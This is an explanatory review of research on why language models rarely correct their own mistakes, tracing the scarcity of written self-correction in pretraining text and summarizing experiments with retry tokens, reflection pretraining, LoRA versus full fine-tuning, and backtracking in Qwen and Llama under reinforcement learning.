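# How rare behaviors in pretraining corpora shape the dispositions of language models

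## Why behavior that is rarely written down might be weak in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, starting with a very large corpus of web pages, books, articles and computer code. People wrote most of that text for others to read, and they usually cleaned it up first. They tend to delete mistakes they find in a draft, so the published text rarely shows someone noticing and correcting one. It also rarely shows someone dropping an approach halfway, admitting that an attempt has failed, or leaving a question open because they don't know the answer. The hypothesis is that language models are weak at these behaviors because their training text contains so few examples of them. If that is right, later training may or may not reliably repair the weakness.

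Training on prediction pushes a model to reproduce the frequencies of its corpus, so behavior that is rarely written down may be weak in the model. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) remark in a footnote to *Physics of Language Models* that writers remove their errors before publishing, so ordinary text may contain few examples of mistakes being corrected. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) provides some early experimental evidence that this matters. On the task it studied, a model trained on written-out searches, including mistakes and backtracking, did substantially better than models trained only on the optimal steps. It is harder to tell whether the absence of such behavior from ordinary text explains the habits of general-purpose models, partly because those models go through several kinds of training.

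### Stages of training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout a large text corpus. Many developers add midtraining, a late stage on a smaller, selected mix of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of answering questions.

Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts paired with the responses it should give. Preference optimization makes the model more likely to give responses that raters prefer. In outcome-reward reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and the reward depends only on whether the final result is right.

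Any of these stages could leave a behavior weak. The people who write SFT examples may also supply polished answers with no visible mistakes. A reward can discourage the behavior too, as when a grader gives no credit for "I don't know" and full credit for a lucky guess. A finished chatbot that never admits an error is therefore poor evidence about pretraining text. Better evidence comes from base models, or from pretraining runs in which researchers change only the corpus.

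A behavior can be weak as a disposition, which is what a model tends to do unprompted in a given situation, or as a capability, which is what it can do when asked. In an example from Ye and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, made a mistake in a math solution, continued to the end, and fixed the mistake only when asked to verify its work. Even the capability was unreliable, because other wordings of the request, including some that named the faulty line, could lead GPT-4o to respond that its solution was correct.

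### Overall and conditional frequency

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers the average of −log *p*(next token | preceding text). That average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the corpus. If 3% of the passages that begin a certain way continue with "however", the best probability to assign to "however" is 3%. Real models only approximate this, because almost every long passage occurs once and the model has to generalize from similar ones. But the target is still a token's frequency *given the preceding text*, so the number of times a phrase appears in the corpus can be a poor guide to how likely the model is to produce it in a particular context.

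Suppose, using invented figures, that a corpus has one million documents and the phrase "I was wrong" appears in 200 of them, an overall frequency of 0.02%. Suppose also that a writer discovers an error on the page in 250 documents, and that these include all 200 that contain the phrase. The conditional frequency, meaning how often the behavior appears in a situation that calls for it, is then 80%. A model that learned these frequencies perfectly would almost never write "I was wrong" overall, but it would do so 80% of the time when a writer had just found a mistake, so the phrase's overall rarity would not weaken the behavior.

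Few such moments remain in the text. Suppose the writers of the million documents caught errors in 400,000 of them and silently deleted the errors in all but 250. Each deletion removed both the error and the writer's response to it, so the corpus has no example of what to do in the other 399,750 cases. Errors that nobody noticed remain in, say, another 100,000 documents, and the text after each one continues as if nothing were wrong. Until the writer reacts, nothing in the text distinguishes a noticed error from an unnoticed one.

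| Documents counted (invented figures) | Number | With "I was wrong" | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.02% |
| Writer discovers an error on the page | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| An error stands on the page, discovered or not | 100,250 | 200 | 0.2% |

Which of the last two rows describes a model's behavior depends on the cues it can use. The 250 documents may be unrepresentative, with many forum threads and diaries and few textbooks. In that case, a model writing like a textbook has almost no examples to draw on of an error followed by a retraction.

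In pretraining, the preceding text always comes from outside the model and often contains information the model lacks, so treating it as evidence improves the next prediction. When the model generates an answer, the preceding text is its own, but it may still give a guess from three sentences back as much weight as a statement by a knowledgeable author. Post-training could make this worse by steering the model towards the voice of an expert, since published expert writing contains little that needs retracting. This is an inference from how training works, and experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

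A behavior that is rare in the training data isn't always weak in the model, because a few hundred documents can be enough for the model to learn it when they tie it to a distinctive cue, such as an odd phrase that occurs nowhere else.

### Repair in speech and in writing

Speech contains many corrections that writing lacks. Conversation researchers use the word *repair* for fixing any trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Colman and Healey (2011), in *The Distribution of Repair in Dialogue*, coded 30 informal British conversations and found 390 repairs in 14,034 words, about one every 36 words or every five turns. In 128 dialogues in which one person described a route on a map for another to draw, the rate was higher, at one every 20 words. The most common types in both sets were repeats and restarts, in which speakers amend their own words before anyone else responds. Schegloff,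 Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, likewise judged self-correction to be "vastly more common than other-correction" in talk.

Listeners prompt further repairs with a "Huh?" or a "Who?". Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted only these listener-prompted repairs in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. They found 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of informal conversation across 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language, or roughly one every 1.4 minutes.

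Most of these repairs are small, such as repeating a syllable or swapping one preposition for another, so the rates are weak evidence of how often people admit to faulty reasoning, in speech or in writing. They do show that speakers continually correct themselves, and writers make many corrections too. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) logged 168,960 volunteers as they copied out short sentences. Backspace and Delete made up 6.3% of keypresses, or 2.29 presses per sentence, and the finished text had an error rate of about 1.2%. Since the volunteers were copying, they were correcting typing errors. People composing their own text presumably delete ideas as well.

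Online chat is a middle case, because it is as quick as talk but still allows private editing. In *Repair*, Meredith and Stokoe (2014) compare Facebook chat with spoken interaction and distinguish "visible" repair, which both parties can see, from "message construction" repair, which only the writer sees. In *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, Mills and Redeker (2023) had pairs of Dutch speakers guide each other through mazes using a chat program that revealed some of these private repairs. The program turned some deletions into spoken-style corrections before passing the message on. If a writer typed "On the top square" and changed the last word before sending, the partner could read "On the top square umm I meant row". An ordinary chat log, which might end up in a corpus, would contain only "On the top row".

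Written discussion does preserve repairs started by someone other than the original writer. Goddard and Gillespie (2025), in *Conversational repairs on Reddit*, sampled 3,750 posts with their comments from 25 Reddit communities. In 58% of these threads, at least one user questioned or corrected what another had written, and 45% of those questions and corrections received no reply. People on Reddit repair their own comments mostly by editing them before posting. Training on such threads gives a model many examples of users challenging someone else's statement, often with no answer from the person they challenged.

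### Reporting bias

Researchers studied how such omissions affect language models before they turned to self-correction. *Reporting bias* is people's tendency to leave the obvious unsaid. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity (1975), speakers give as much information as the occasion requires and no more, so they rarely mention that a banana is yellow. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues point out in *The World of an Octopus* (2021) that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitized books.

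To see whether models inherit the distortion, Paik and colleagues asked crowd workers how often 521 common objects appear in each of 11 colors. They then had 14 text-only models, all small by later standards, fill in the color in sentences such as "Most bananas are …". For objects with one typical color, the models' answers matched the counts in books more closely than the human ratings, with average correlations of 63 and 40 (out of 100).

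Larger models did much better. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) reports the same test on models of up to 540 billion parameters. Picking the most frequent color in Google's book counts gives the right answer for 43.9% of the single-color objects, and the best small model reached 42.9%. With five solved examples in the prompt, OpenAI's largest GPT-3 reached 82.3% and Google's PaLM-540B 80.8%. The comparison is limited because the book counts are only a stand-in for the models' training text and cover only two- and three-word phrases. Longer passages may well state the usual color.

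Without the five examples, PaLM-540B named the right color for only 53% of the single-color objects. This bears on dispositions because the model already contained much of the knowledge but did not produce it when given only the question.

Scaling has not fixed every case. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared the probabilities that five base models gave to paired sentences. The models almost always gave higher probabilities to possible events than to impossible ones (a teacher buying a laptop, against a laptop buying a teacher). They less consistently gave higher probabilities to likely events than to unlikely ones (a nanny tutoring a boy, against a boy tutoring a nanny). Reporting bias could be part of the reason, since how often people write about an event is a poor guide to how often it happens.

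The clearest failures come from models that combine images and text. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a web-scale collection of captioned images, express a spatial relation. People write "a cat and a dog" without saying which is on the left. On tests of spatial relations, counting, negation and time, more data and parameters did not produce the missing skills by default. Captions from annotators who were told to include such details did help.

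Kamath and colleagues also suggest why color is easier. Black looks much the same on shoes and on a horse, so a model can combine a color and an object that it has rarely seen together in training. "Before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so learning one helps little with the other.

Self-correction is hard to place on this scale. People often point out each other's errors and apologize in print, but a writer rarely makes a claim and withdraws it a line later. If a large model can combine the common parts, it might need very few complete examples.

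The improvement in color judgments may not carry over to behavior, though. A question about the color of bananas has a correct answer, and a model that infers more from its text gets closer to it. But when a polished essay contains an error its writer didn't notice, the accurate prediction is that the essay continues without correcting it. A larger base model should get better at that prediction too.

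### Three possible results of scarcity

If scarcity does matter, one possibility is that the model never learns a rare behavior, such as correcting its own mistakes. Asking for the behavior would then produce nothing useful, or an imitation in which the model apologizes and repeats the mistake. Reinforcement learning would also work poorly, because it can strengthen only what the model sometimes does. This depends on coverage, which is whether a base model gives a good response enough probability for post-training to find and strengthen it. If a model corrects itself in one attempt out of 100, then 16 attempts at a problem include at least one correction about 15% of the time. At one in 100,000, the chance is about 0.016%, and a training run may contain almost no examples to reward.

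Alternatively, the model learns the behavior but seldom produces it. For example, it can retract a claim, but the answers it generates don't resemble the passages in the corpus that contain retractions. In that case, a request, a few examples in the prompt or a little fine-tuning should be enough to bring out the behavior, much as five examples were enough to bring out PaLM's knowledge of colors.

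The model might also learn to correct mistakes, but only those of other speakers. Reviewers, teachers and commenters correct mistakes in writing every day, nearly always someone else's. From such text, a model could learn that a correction follows an error when the speaker changes. It would then catch a mistake in a user's message but leave the same mistake uncorrected in its own answer. Asking the model in general terms whether it can find errors would not reveal this, because it can find them in other people's writing. A test has to keep the mistake the same and vary only who appears to have made it.

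## Correcting mistakes in synthetic math

The clearest controlled test of the hypothesis changes only the pretraining text. Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch on math problems with worked solutions. Some were trained only on error-free solutions, and others on retry data, in which solutions contain mistakes and immediate corrections. In the main comparison, the models had no post-training, so neither a shortage of fine-tuning examples nor a discouraging reward can explain the differences between them.

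### Building the retry data

The problems come from iGSM, a family of computer-generated word problems at grade-school level. Each problem describes several quantities, some of which depend on others, such as the number of backpacks in each of a school's studios, and asks for one of them. A solver can compute a quantity only after computing everything it depends on. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, so the calculations are easy and the main difficulty is finding the right order of steps. There are more than 90 trillion solution templates, too many for a model to memorize. A program can check every step of a model's solution.

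The most common mistake on these problems is to start on a quantity too early, before working out its inputs. A model can't delete what it has already written, so an early start normally ruins the solution. Retry data provides a way out, a special token written as [BACK], which abandons the step just begun. Here is an invented example in a simplified version of the format:

> Problem: Each shelf holds 8 boxes. The number of pens in each box is 5 more than the number of boxes on each shelf. How many pens does each shelf hold?
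>
> Solution: Define boxes per shelf as b; so b = 8. Define pens per shelf as [BACK]. Define pens per box as p; so p = 5 + b = 5 + 8 = 13. Define pens per shelf as t; so t = b × p = 8 × 13 = 12. Answer: 12.

The second step of the solution is the inserted error, because nobody can work out the pens per shelf before the pens per box. (The final product is 104, which leaves 12 after division by 23.)

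The retry rate *p* controls how many errors the data contains. Before each step, the generator inserts a wrong quantity and [BACK] with probability *p*. After each error, it draws again with the same probability, so the chance of at least two errors in a row is *p*². The expected number of errors per step is *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a retry rate of 0.2 and 1 at a rate of 0.5.

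Ye and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, about 39 billion for the easier of their two problem sets, so the models with retry data had no more text to learn from than the others. Because inserted errors make solutions longer, the models with retry data saw fewer problems, and any benefit from the errors had to outweigh that loss. All the models had the architecture of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model from 2019, with an updated method of encoding word positions.

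### Accuracy on longer problems

Training problems in the easier set need at most 15 operations. At that length every model solved more than 99% of the test problems, so there were almost no mistakes to correct. The models differed on problems longer than those they had seen in training. The table gives accuracy at 23 operations, the longest in this set, for versions of the problems with the question after the description and before it.

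| Retry rate in pretraining | Question last | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 77.7% | 78.3% |
| 0.05 | 83.9% | 78.8% |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 81.7% |
| 0.2 | 91.6% | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 93.6% | 94.5% |

The harder set shows the same pattern. With training problems of up to 21 operations and test problems of 32, a retry rate of 0.5 raised accuracy from 84.0% to 93.9% with the question last and from 85.3% to 93.7% with it first. Each figure is the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating answers. Taking the best result raises every model's figure somewhat, but it can't plausibly account for a gap of 16 points.

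Despite the many errors in their training data, models trained at a retry rate of 0.2 made few errors themselves, using [BACK] fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems. At a rate of 0.5, the average was between two and four.

The explanation is that each particular error is less likely in the data than a correct continuation. Suppose, as Ye and colleagues do, that a step has two correct continuations and eight possible errors. At a retry rate of 0.5, the eight errors share half of the probability, about 6% each, and the two correct continuations share the other half, 25% each. A model that writes the most probable continuation will therefore choose a correct one. The training data also shows what to do after an error, because every error in it is followed by [BACK]. The conditional frequency of correcting an error is thus 100% at any retry rate above zero, and raising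 the rate only gives the model more examples to learn from.

For the same reason, there was little need to mask the errors, which means leaving the wrong quantities out of the training loss so that the model sees them as context but doesn't learn to predict them. At a retry rate of 0.5, average accuracy across all the tests was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it, though masking did reduce the number of retries. With or without masking, the models almost never computed unnecessary quantities, except on a test that changed which quantity the problem asked for. The model trained on error-free data also computed unnecessary quantities on that test.

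Some of the higher accuracy might come from avoiding mistakes rather than correcting them, because a wrong quantity followed by [BACK] also teaches the model which quantities aren't ready yet. Blocking [BACK] at test time and measuring how much accuracy falls could separate the two effects, but Ye and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Detecting errors and correcting them

Models pretrained only on error-free solutions can detect many errors. Ye and colleagues showed this with a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They froze the model except for a very small update to its embedding layer, which converts tokens into vectors. Just after the model named a quantity, the probe predicted whether that quantity could be computed yet, with 99% accuracy across all quantities. It detected the first mistake in the model's own solutions about 60% of the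 time.

They then used the probe to trigger retries. When the probe flagged a step, the system deleted the step and had the model generate another, up to ten times per solution. On the 23-operation problems with the question last, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. Beam search, which keeps several candidate solutions and continues the most probable ones, didn't noticeably help even with 32 candidates. Pretraining on retry data had brought accuracy on the same problems to about 94%.

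Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting mistakes is a different skill from detecting them. They conjecture that after a mistake the model has to revise its internal computations to find another step, and that sampling again doesn't make it do this. But the regeneration experiment only weakly supports this, because accuracy improved considerably when they replaced the probe with a perfect error detector, so much of the shortfall came from missed errors and false alarms. Retry data may have helped partly by making the models better at detecting their own mistakes.

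### Fine-tuning on retry data

A more direct test is to take the model pretrained on error-free solutions and fine-tune it on retry data. Ye and colleagues first tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which is popular because it trains far fewer parameters than ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix *W* and learns two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to *W*. If *W* is 768 × 768, as in these models, *B* is 768 × *r* and *A* is *r* × 768, where *r* is the rank. At rank 8, *B* and *A* together have 12,288 trainable parameters, about 2% of the 589,824 in *W*.

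The table shows results for the 23-operation problems with the question last, using retry data at a rate of 0.2 without masking.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pretraining without errors | 77.7% |
| Then LoRA on retry data, rank 4 | 63.3% |
| Then LoRA on retry data, rank 256 | 78.8% |
| Then full fine-tuning on retry data | 88.3% |
| Pretraining on retry data from the start | 91.6% |

LoRA made the model worse at low ranks and barely helped at high ranks. Masking the errors prevented most of the damage but didn't raise accuracy above 79.3%. Too little training is unlikely to explain these results, since the LoRA runs on this problem set used as many tokens as pretraining.

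Full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, did teach the model to correct errors, but it used as many tokens as the original pretraining. Ye and colleagues regard it as continued pretraining and found it no better than pretraining on retry data from the start with the same total number of tokens. They recommend putting corrections into pretraining data and strongly discourage leaving them to fine-tuning.

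The experiment doesn't fully support that advice. LoRA changed only the embeddings and two of the matrices in each attention layer. Ye and colleagues describe its highest rank as almost equivalent to full fine-tuning, but the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of the weights in each GPT-2 block, stayed frozen. They also didn't study how much retry data full fine-tuning needs, so much less might have been enough. The experiment does show that a model with no corrections in its pretraining text can learn to make them later, but not with this form of LoRA.

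### A parallel in protein sequencing

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models*, tried a similar method on peptides, which are short proteins. Their model reads measurements from a mass spectrometer and writes out the peptide's amino acids one by one. The usual vocabulary for this task contains only amino acids, so a model cannot withdraw one after writing it. The researchers added a "reflect" token and inserted wrong amino acids into the training sequences, each followed by the new token and the right amino acid. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they masked the errors.

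The model used the reflect token in 2.3% of its test outputs after pretraining with errors in 60% of sequences, and in 4.5% after pretraining with errors in 90%. A model trained on the token only in fine-tuning never used it. The paper gives no details of the fine-tuning run, so this may confirm the math result less strongly than it appears to. If the run was short or had a low learning rate, the model might not have learned the new token.

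The pretrained models did use the token, but it mostly had no effect. In the model with 90% errors, 12.7% of reflections corrected an error and 67.8% repeated the same amino acid. The remaining fifth changed the prediction without fixing anything. If each output that used the token contained one reflection, about 0.6% of sequences included a successful correction. Yet the share of peptides that the model got entirely right rose from 52% to 60%, averaged over nine species. Self-correction can't explain most of that rise. Zhang and colleagues think the inserted errors also reduced overfitting, because they change from batch to batch and make the sequences harder to memorize. The standard model's error on held-out data began to rise during training, while the models trained with inserted errors kept improving.

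### From artificial errors to ordinary text

Both experiments used small models, artificial errors, a special token and one narrow task. Their training data also lacked the unnoticed errors that are common on the web. Every mistake in the iGSM data is followed immediately by [BACK]. By contrast, a model trained on web pages may first have to unlearn carrying on after an error.

Artificial errors are also hard to produce outside a generated dataset. Ye and colleagues tried an easier method that needs only a correct solution. It copies the name of a quantity from a later step, inserts it too early and adds [BACK]. At a retry rate of 0.1, this worked about as well as real errors. Average accuracy across the tests was 95.5%, compared with 91.8% for error-free data. At a rate of 0.5, the average fell to 74.6%. Some of the copied quantities could correctly have come earlier, so the data sometimes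 trained the model to abandon a valid step.

*RetrySQL* (Raczkowska, Belluzzo and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to turning English questions into SQL database queries. The researchers used OpenCoder, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, already pretrained on code. GPT-4o wrote reasoning steps for 9,135 training questions, and the researchers then inserted steps from later in the reasoning as errors. Updating all the weights on the error-free version gave 54.7% accuracy, and the best retry version gave 58.7%. The results were less consistent on questions labeled challenging, where the best retry rate gained about four points over error-free training but three of the five rates did worse.

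This experiment gives evidence about how much data repair takes. Raczkowska and colleagues call their method continued pretraining, but it needed fewer than 10,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with what Ye and colleagues used. They also report that LoRA failed, with accuracies between 11.7% and 50.1% depending on the rank. However, they ran LoRA only on the retry data, and without a run on error-free data, we can't tell whether it failed to teach correction or was just worse at teaching the database task.

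*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested models that had learned only from ordinary text, which neither of the previous experiments did. It used 40 checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OLMo-2, a family of open models. The researchers gave each checkpoint a worked solution containing a mistake, added the word "Wait," and let it continue. All 40 checkpoints recovered at least once on grade-school math problems with planted mistakes, and 28 did so on problems that the model itself had got wrong.

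Those two counts aren't directly comparable. The set of planted mistakes had 9,070 examples, which gave a checkpoint many chances to succeed once. The sets of the models' own mistakes had only 68 to 140 examples, all from problems that every checkpoint of that model size had failed. The trends over training are more informative. Accuracy after planted mistakes correlated strongly with the logarithm of pretraining compute (0.84). For the models' own mistakes, the rate of explicitly pointing out an error also correlated strongly with it (0.75), but accuracy correlated much less (0.26). As in the synthetic experiments, the models' ability to notice errors therefore improved more reliably than their ability to fix them, although their own mistakes were harder to fix than the planted ones.

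The word "Wait," also accounts for some of the corrections, because it prompts the model to make one. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) reports that without such a cue, a pretrained model reflects on its own work in about 0.6% of cases on a set of competition math problems. Even at that rate, 16 attempts at a problem would include at least one reflection about 9% of the time.

This low but nonzero rate may explain why LoRA has worked on larger models. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter chat model, on long solutions written by a reasoning model. These solutions contain many checks, doubts and changes of approach. LoRA training on 7,000 of them raised the score on AIME 2024, a math competition with 30 problems, from 16.7% to 40.0%. Full fine-tuning reached 33.3%, two problems fewer,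 and the two methods scored about the same on four other tests.

Qwen had almost certainly seen people correct mistakes in its pretraining text, while the error-free iGSM model had never seen a correction. LoRA may strengthen a behavior that a model already has some tendency towards but be poor at creating a new one. Qwen is also hundreds of times larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. LoRA also isn't reliable for every multi-step behavior. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026), a model trained with LoRA predicted held-out conversations better than a fully fine-tuned one but was worse at following the procedures in them.

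A model can also learn the language of self-correction without getting better at correcting itself. When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the reasoning steps from their training solutions, the resulting model used words such as "wait" 45 times as often as the original model. Its average score on four math tests fell from 56.7% before this training to 53.5%. *First Try Matters* (2025) likewise finds that most reflections by reasoning models leave the answer unchanged, even though training on solutions with more reflections improves accuracy.

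McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, pushed models off topic by altering their internal activations during generation. They then measured separately how often the models explicitly started again and whether the new attempt was better. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on synthetic examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more likely to improve the response.

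## Backtracking and checking in Qwen and Llama

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does, so the same training may help one model much more than another if pretraining left them with different habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied such a case by training two base models of about the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player uses basic arithmetic to reach a target from a few given numbers. Both models had similarly low scores at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

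Each model made four attempts at each problem. A correct answer earned 1 point, and using the right format earned 0.1. The reward was the same for both models and didn't depend on how they reasoned, so it can't explain the gap by itself. A difference in fine-tuning data probably didn't cause the gap either, because both were base models, though a developer can mix similar data into pretraining.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen. The same model went from near zero to about 58% on Countdown by step 250, and it checked its work and backtracked more as it improved. *OctoThinker* (2025) reports a similar gap between the two base models on ordinary math problems, but Llama had a more basic problem there. It typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Too little backtracking may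 be only one of several reasons Llama learns less from reinforcement learning.

### The four behaviors

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the models differed in four problem-solving habits. The table illustrates these habits with a Countdown problem from the paper, in which the player must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. The example lines are invented.

| Behavior | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
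| Verification | Checking a result | "30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43, which is too high." |
| Backtracking | Abandoning an approach that isn't working | "Adding 30 and 25 won't work, so I'll subtract." |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the goal | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other numbers must make 8." |
| Subgoal setting | Choosing an intermediate step to aim for | "First I'll get 5 from 30 and 25." |

The attempt would then finish with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32.

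*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) includes a real attempt by a model trained by reinforcement learning to make 194 from 14, 17, 2, 45 and 8. The model first added all five numbers and got 86. Then it multiplied 45 by 2, added the rest and got 129. It wrote "This doesn't work" and began looking for another combination, which is backtracking in the sense Gandhi and colleagues use.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, counted how often each habit occurred in the models' answers. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four habits considerably more often than Llama. From around step 30 of training, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it verified and backtracked more often. Llama did little of either throughout.

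Llama-3.1-70B, a base model more than 20 times as large as the small Llama, showed more of these behaviors than the smaller model but still backtracked little. Its rates were lower than those of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen for all four behaviors. Something other than size must therefore explain much of the difference, and the training text is an obvious candidate.

Qwen wrote fewer explicit checks later in training. Its early output included comments that a product was too high, but eventually it just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Training on outcomes can remove visible checking even when the pretraining corpus contained it, so a low count of checks in a finished model is poor evidence that checking was rare in the corpus.

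### Priming before reinforcement learning

Comparing Qwen and Llama can't show that the four behaviors caused the gap, since the models differ in many other ways. Gandhi and colleagues therefore gave the models a short round of SFT, which they call priming, before repeating the reinforcement learning. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown problems using only the behaviors they requested. One set of solutions used all four behaviors, one used backtracking alone, and three paired backtracking with one of the others. Each set had 1,000 training examples, and the models went through it five times.

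Two more sets served as controls. One left the space for reasoning empty. The other filled it with placeholder tokens to the same length as the solutions with all four behaviors, to test whether the models benefited just from writing more before they answered. A variant of the four-behavior set contained only solutions that ended in a wrong answer.

| Llama's priming | Countdown accuracy after reinforcement learning |
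|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty or placeholder reasoning | About 30–35% |
| All four behaviors | At least about as high as Qwen's |
| All four behaviors, wrong answers only | The same as with correct answers included |

So a thousand examples were enough to close the gap, and they didn't have to be correct. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* describes a similar comparison in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a larger chat model, was first trained on either its own correct or its own incorrect solutions. After reinforcement learning, the two versions scored 37.5% and 40.5% respectively, a small difference. A model can still learn from wrong solutions how to notice that an attempt has failed and try another, and it can later learn from the reward which attempts succeed.

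Neither control contained any written reasoning, so the arithmetic and step-by-step layout of Claude's solutions, rather than the behaviors, could explain the results. A stricter control would have used ordinary worked solutions of the same length, with no checks or changes of direction. Because all five behavior sets included backtracking, the experiment also can't show whether verification would have been enough without it.

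*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* comes closer to the missing control, because both of its fine-tuning sets for Llama-3.2-3B contained reasoning, one as conversations and the other as monologues. After 70 steps of reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on conversations solved 11% of problems and the one fine-tuned on monologues solved 5%, and the gap widened later. The form of the reasoning therefore seems to matter as well as its presence. One possible reason is that a conversation gives one speaker occasion to correct another, and most written corrections are by one person of another.

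Priming might also have worked because Claude is a stronger model and its solutions taught Llama how to play. *SkillFactory* avoids this problem by using no stronger teacher. It rearranges a model's own samples into the format of the desired skills, then fine-tunes the model on the result. This lowered performance at first, but after reinforcement learning the model generalized better to harder versions of the task. If a model's own text is enough, the model may already be able to do each step and lack only the habit of combining attempts in a certain way.

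The priming experiments also show that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each weaken these behaviors. When Gandhi and colleagues primed Qwen on empty reasoning, it stopped exploring the behaviors it had shown without priming. After priming on all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but reduced backward chaining and subgoal setting. Those two persisted when the priming examples had paired them only with backtracking, so which behaviors a reward suppresses depends partly on which others the model has available.

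### Backtracking in math text

If pretraining text causes the difference, backtracking should be rare in at least some of it. Gandhi and colleagues looked for all four behaviors in 200,000 randomly sampled documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two large collections of mathematical web pages. They used Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger version of the model they were studying, to count how often each behavior occurred in each document. From the average counts per document, they concluded that backtracking and verification are infrequent even in text selected for mathematics.

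These averages measure overall frequency. Many mathematical web pages are reference material, such as a list of a mathematician's publications, and contain no attempt to solve a problem. Estimating the conditional frequency would require finding the documents in which a writer runs into trouble on a problem, then counting how many show a change of approach. Even that would miss the failed attempts that writers deleted.

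The averages also can't explain why Qwen and Llama differ. If mathematical web text rarely shows backtracking, that should limit every model trained on it. Scarcity explains the gap only if Qwen's corpus contained more backtracking than Llama's, and neither Alibaba nor Meta has released its corpus. Qwen may have trained on more worked problems, or on solutions written by earlier models, which may not resemble human web pages.

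### Training on enriched math text

In the remaining experiment, Gandhi and colleagues changed the text that Llama learned from. They sorted OpenWebMath documents into an enriched set, which showed the four behaviors, and a control set, which showed minimal signs of them. They then used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite every document as a question, a passage of first-person thinking and an answer. Each rewritten set contained 8.3 million tokens. They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-3B on each set and then applied the same reinforcement learning on Countdown to both copies.

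The copy trained on enriched text reached about the same accuracy as Qwen and kept using the behaviors throughout. The copy trained on behavior-poor text improved little and behaved much like the original Llama. The text came from a broad range of web pages, so the benefit didn't depend on Countdown examples, as it might have in the priming experiment.

Gandhi and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-32B different instructions for rewriting the two sets. They asked for thinking that contained the target behaviors in the enriched set, but not in the control set. Qwen may therefore have added some of the backtracking in the enriched set itself, although they describe the rewriting as preserving the presence or absence of the behaviors in the source documents. If so, Llama was partly learning the habit from a larger Qwen model. The control does rule out Qwen's general writing style and the question-and-answer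 format as the cause, because both sets had them.

The two sets may also differ in subject matter. Pages that show people checking and backtracking probably contain more worked problems, and fewer definitions and announcements, than pages that don't. Matching the number of tokens doesn't correct for this. A cleaner comparison would use two versions of each document, one with the behaviors and one without.

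*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* calls this stage pretraining, but according to its code repository, the researchers ran it as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rewritten data. The stage also used very little data. OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the same period, trained on 4 trillion tokens, about 480,000 times as many as either set contained. And the stage came right at the end, when a small amount of text can have a large effect on a model's habits.

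Llama needed little new text before reinforcement learning could improve it, perhaps because its corpus, like that of the Qwen model that learned from LoRA, already contained examples of backtracking and checking. But the experiment can't show that Llama was weak to begin with because its corpus had too few such examples. Testing that would require pretraining Llama from scratch on a corpus with more of them.

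### Reflection already present after pretraining

Other researchers have found signs of the same behaviors in base models generally, which seems to conflict with the claim that Llama lacks them. The Essential AI checkpoints described earlier could correct a faulty solution when it was followed by "Wait," and this ability appeared early in training. One OLMo-2-7B checkpoint, trained on only 38 billion tokens (about 1% of its eventual total), wrote after this cue that 42.6 "is not a whole number".

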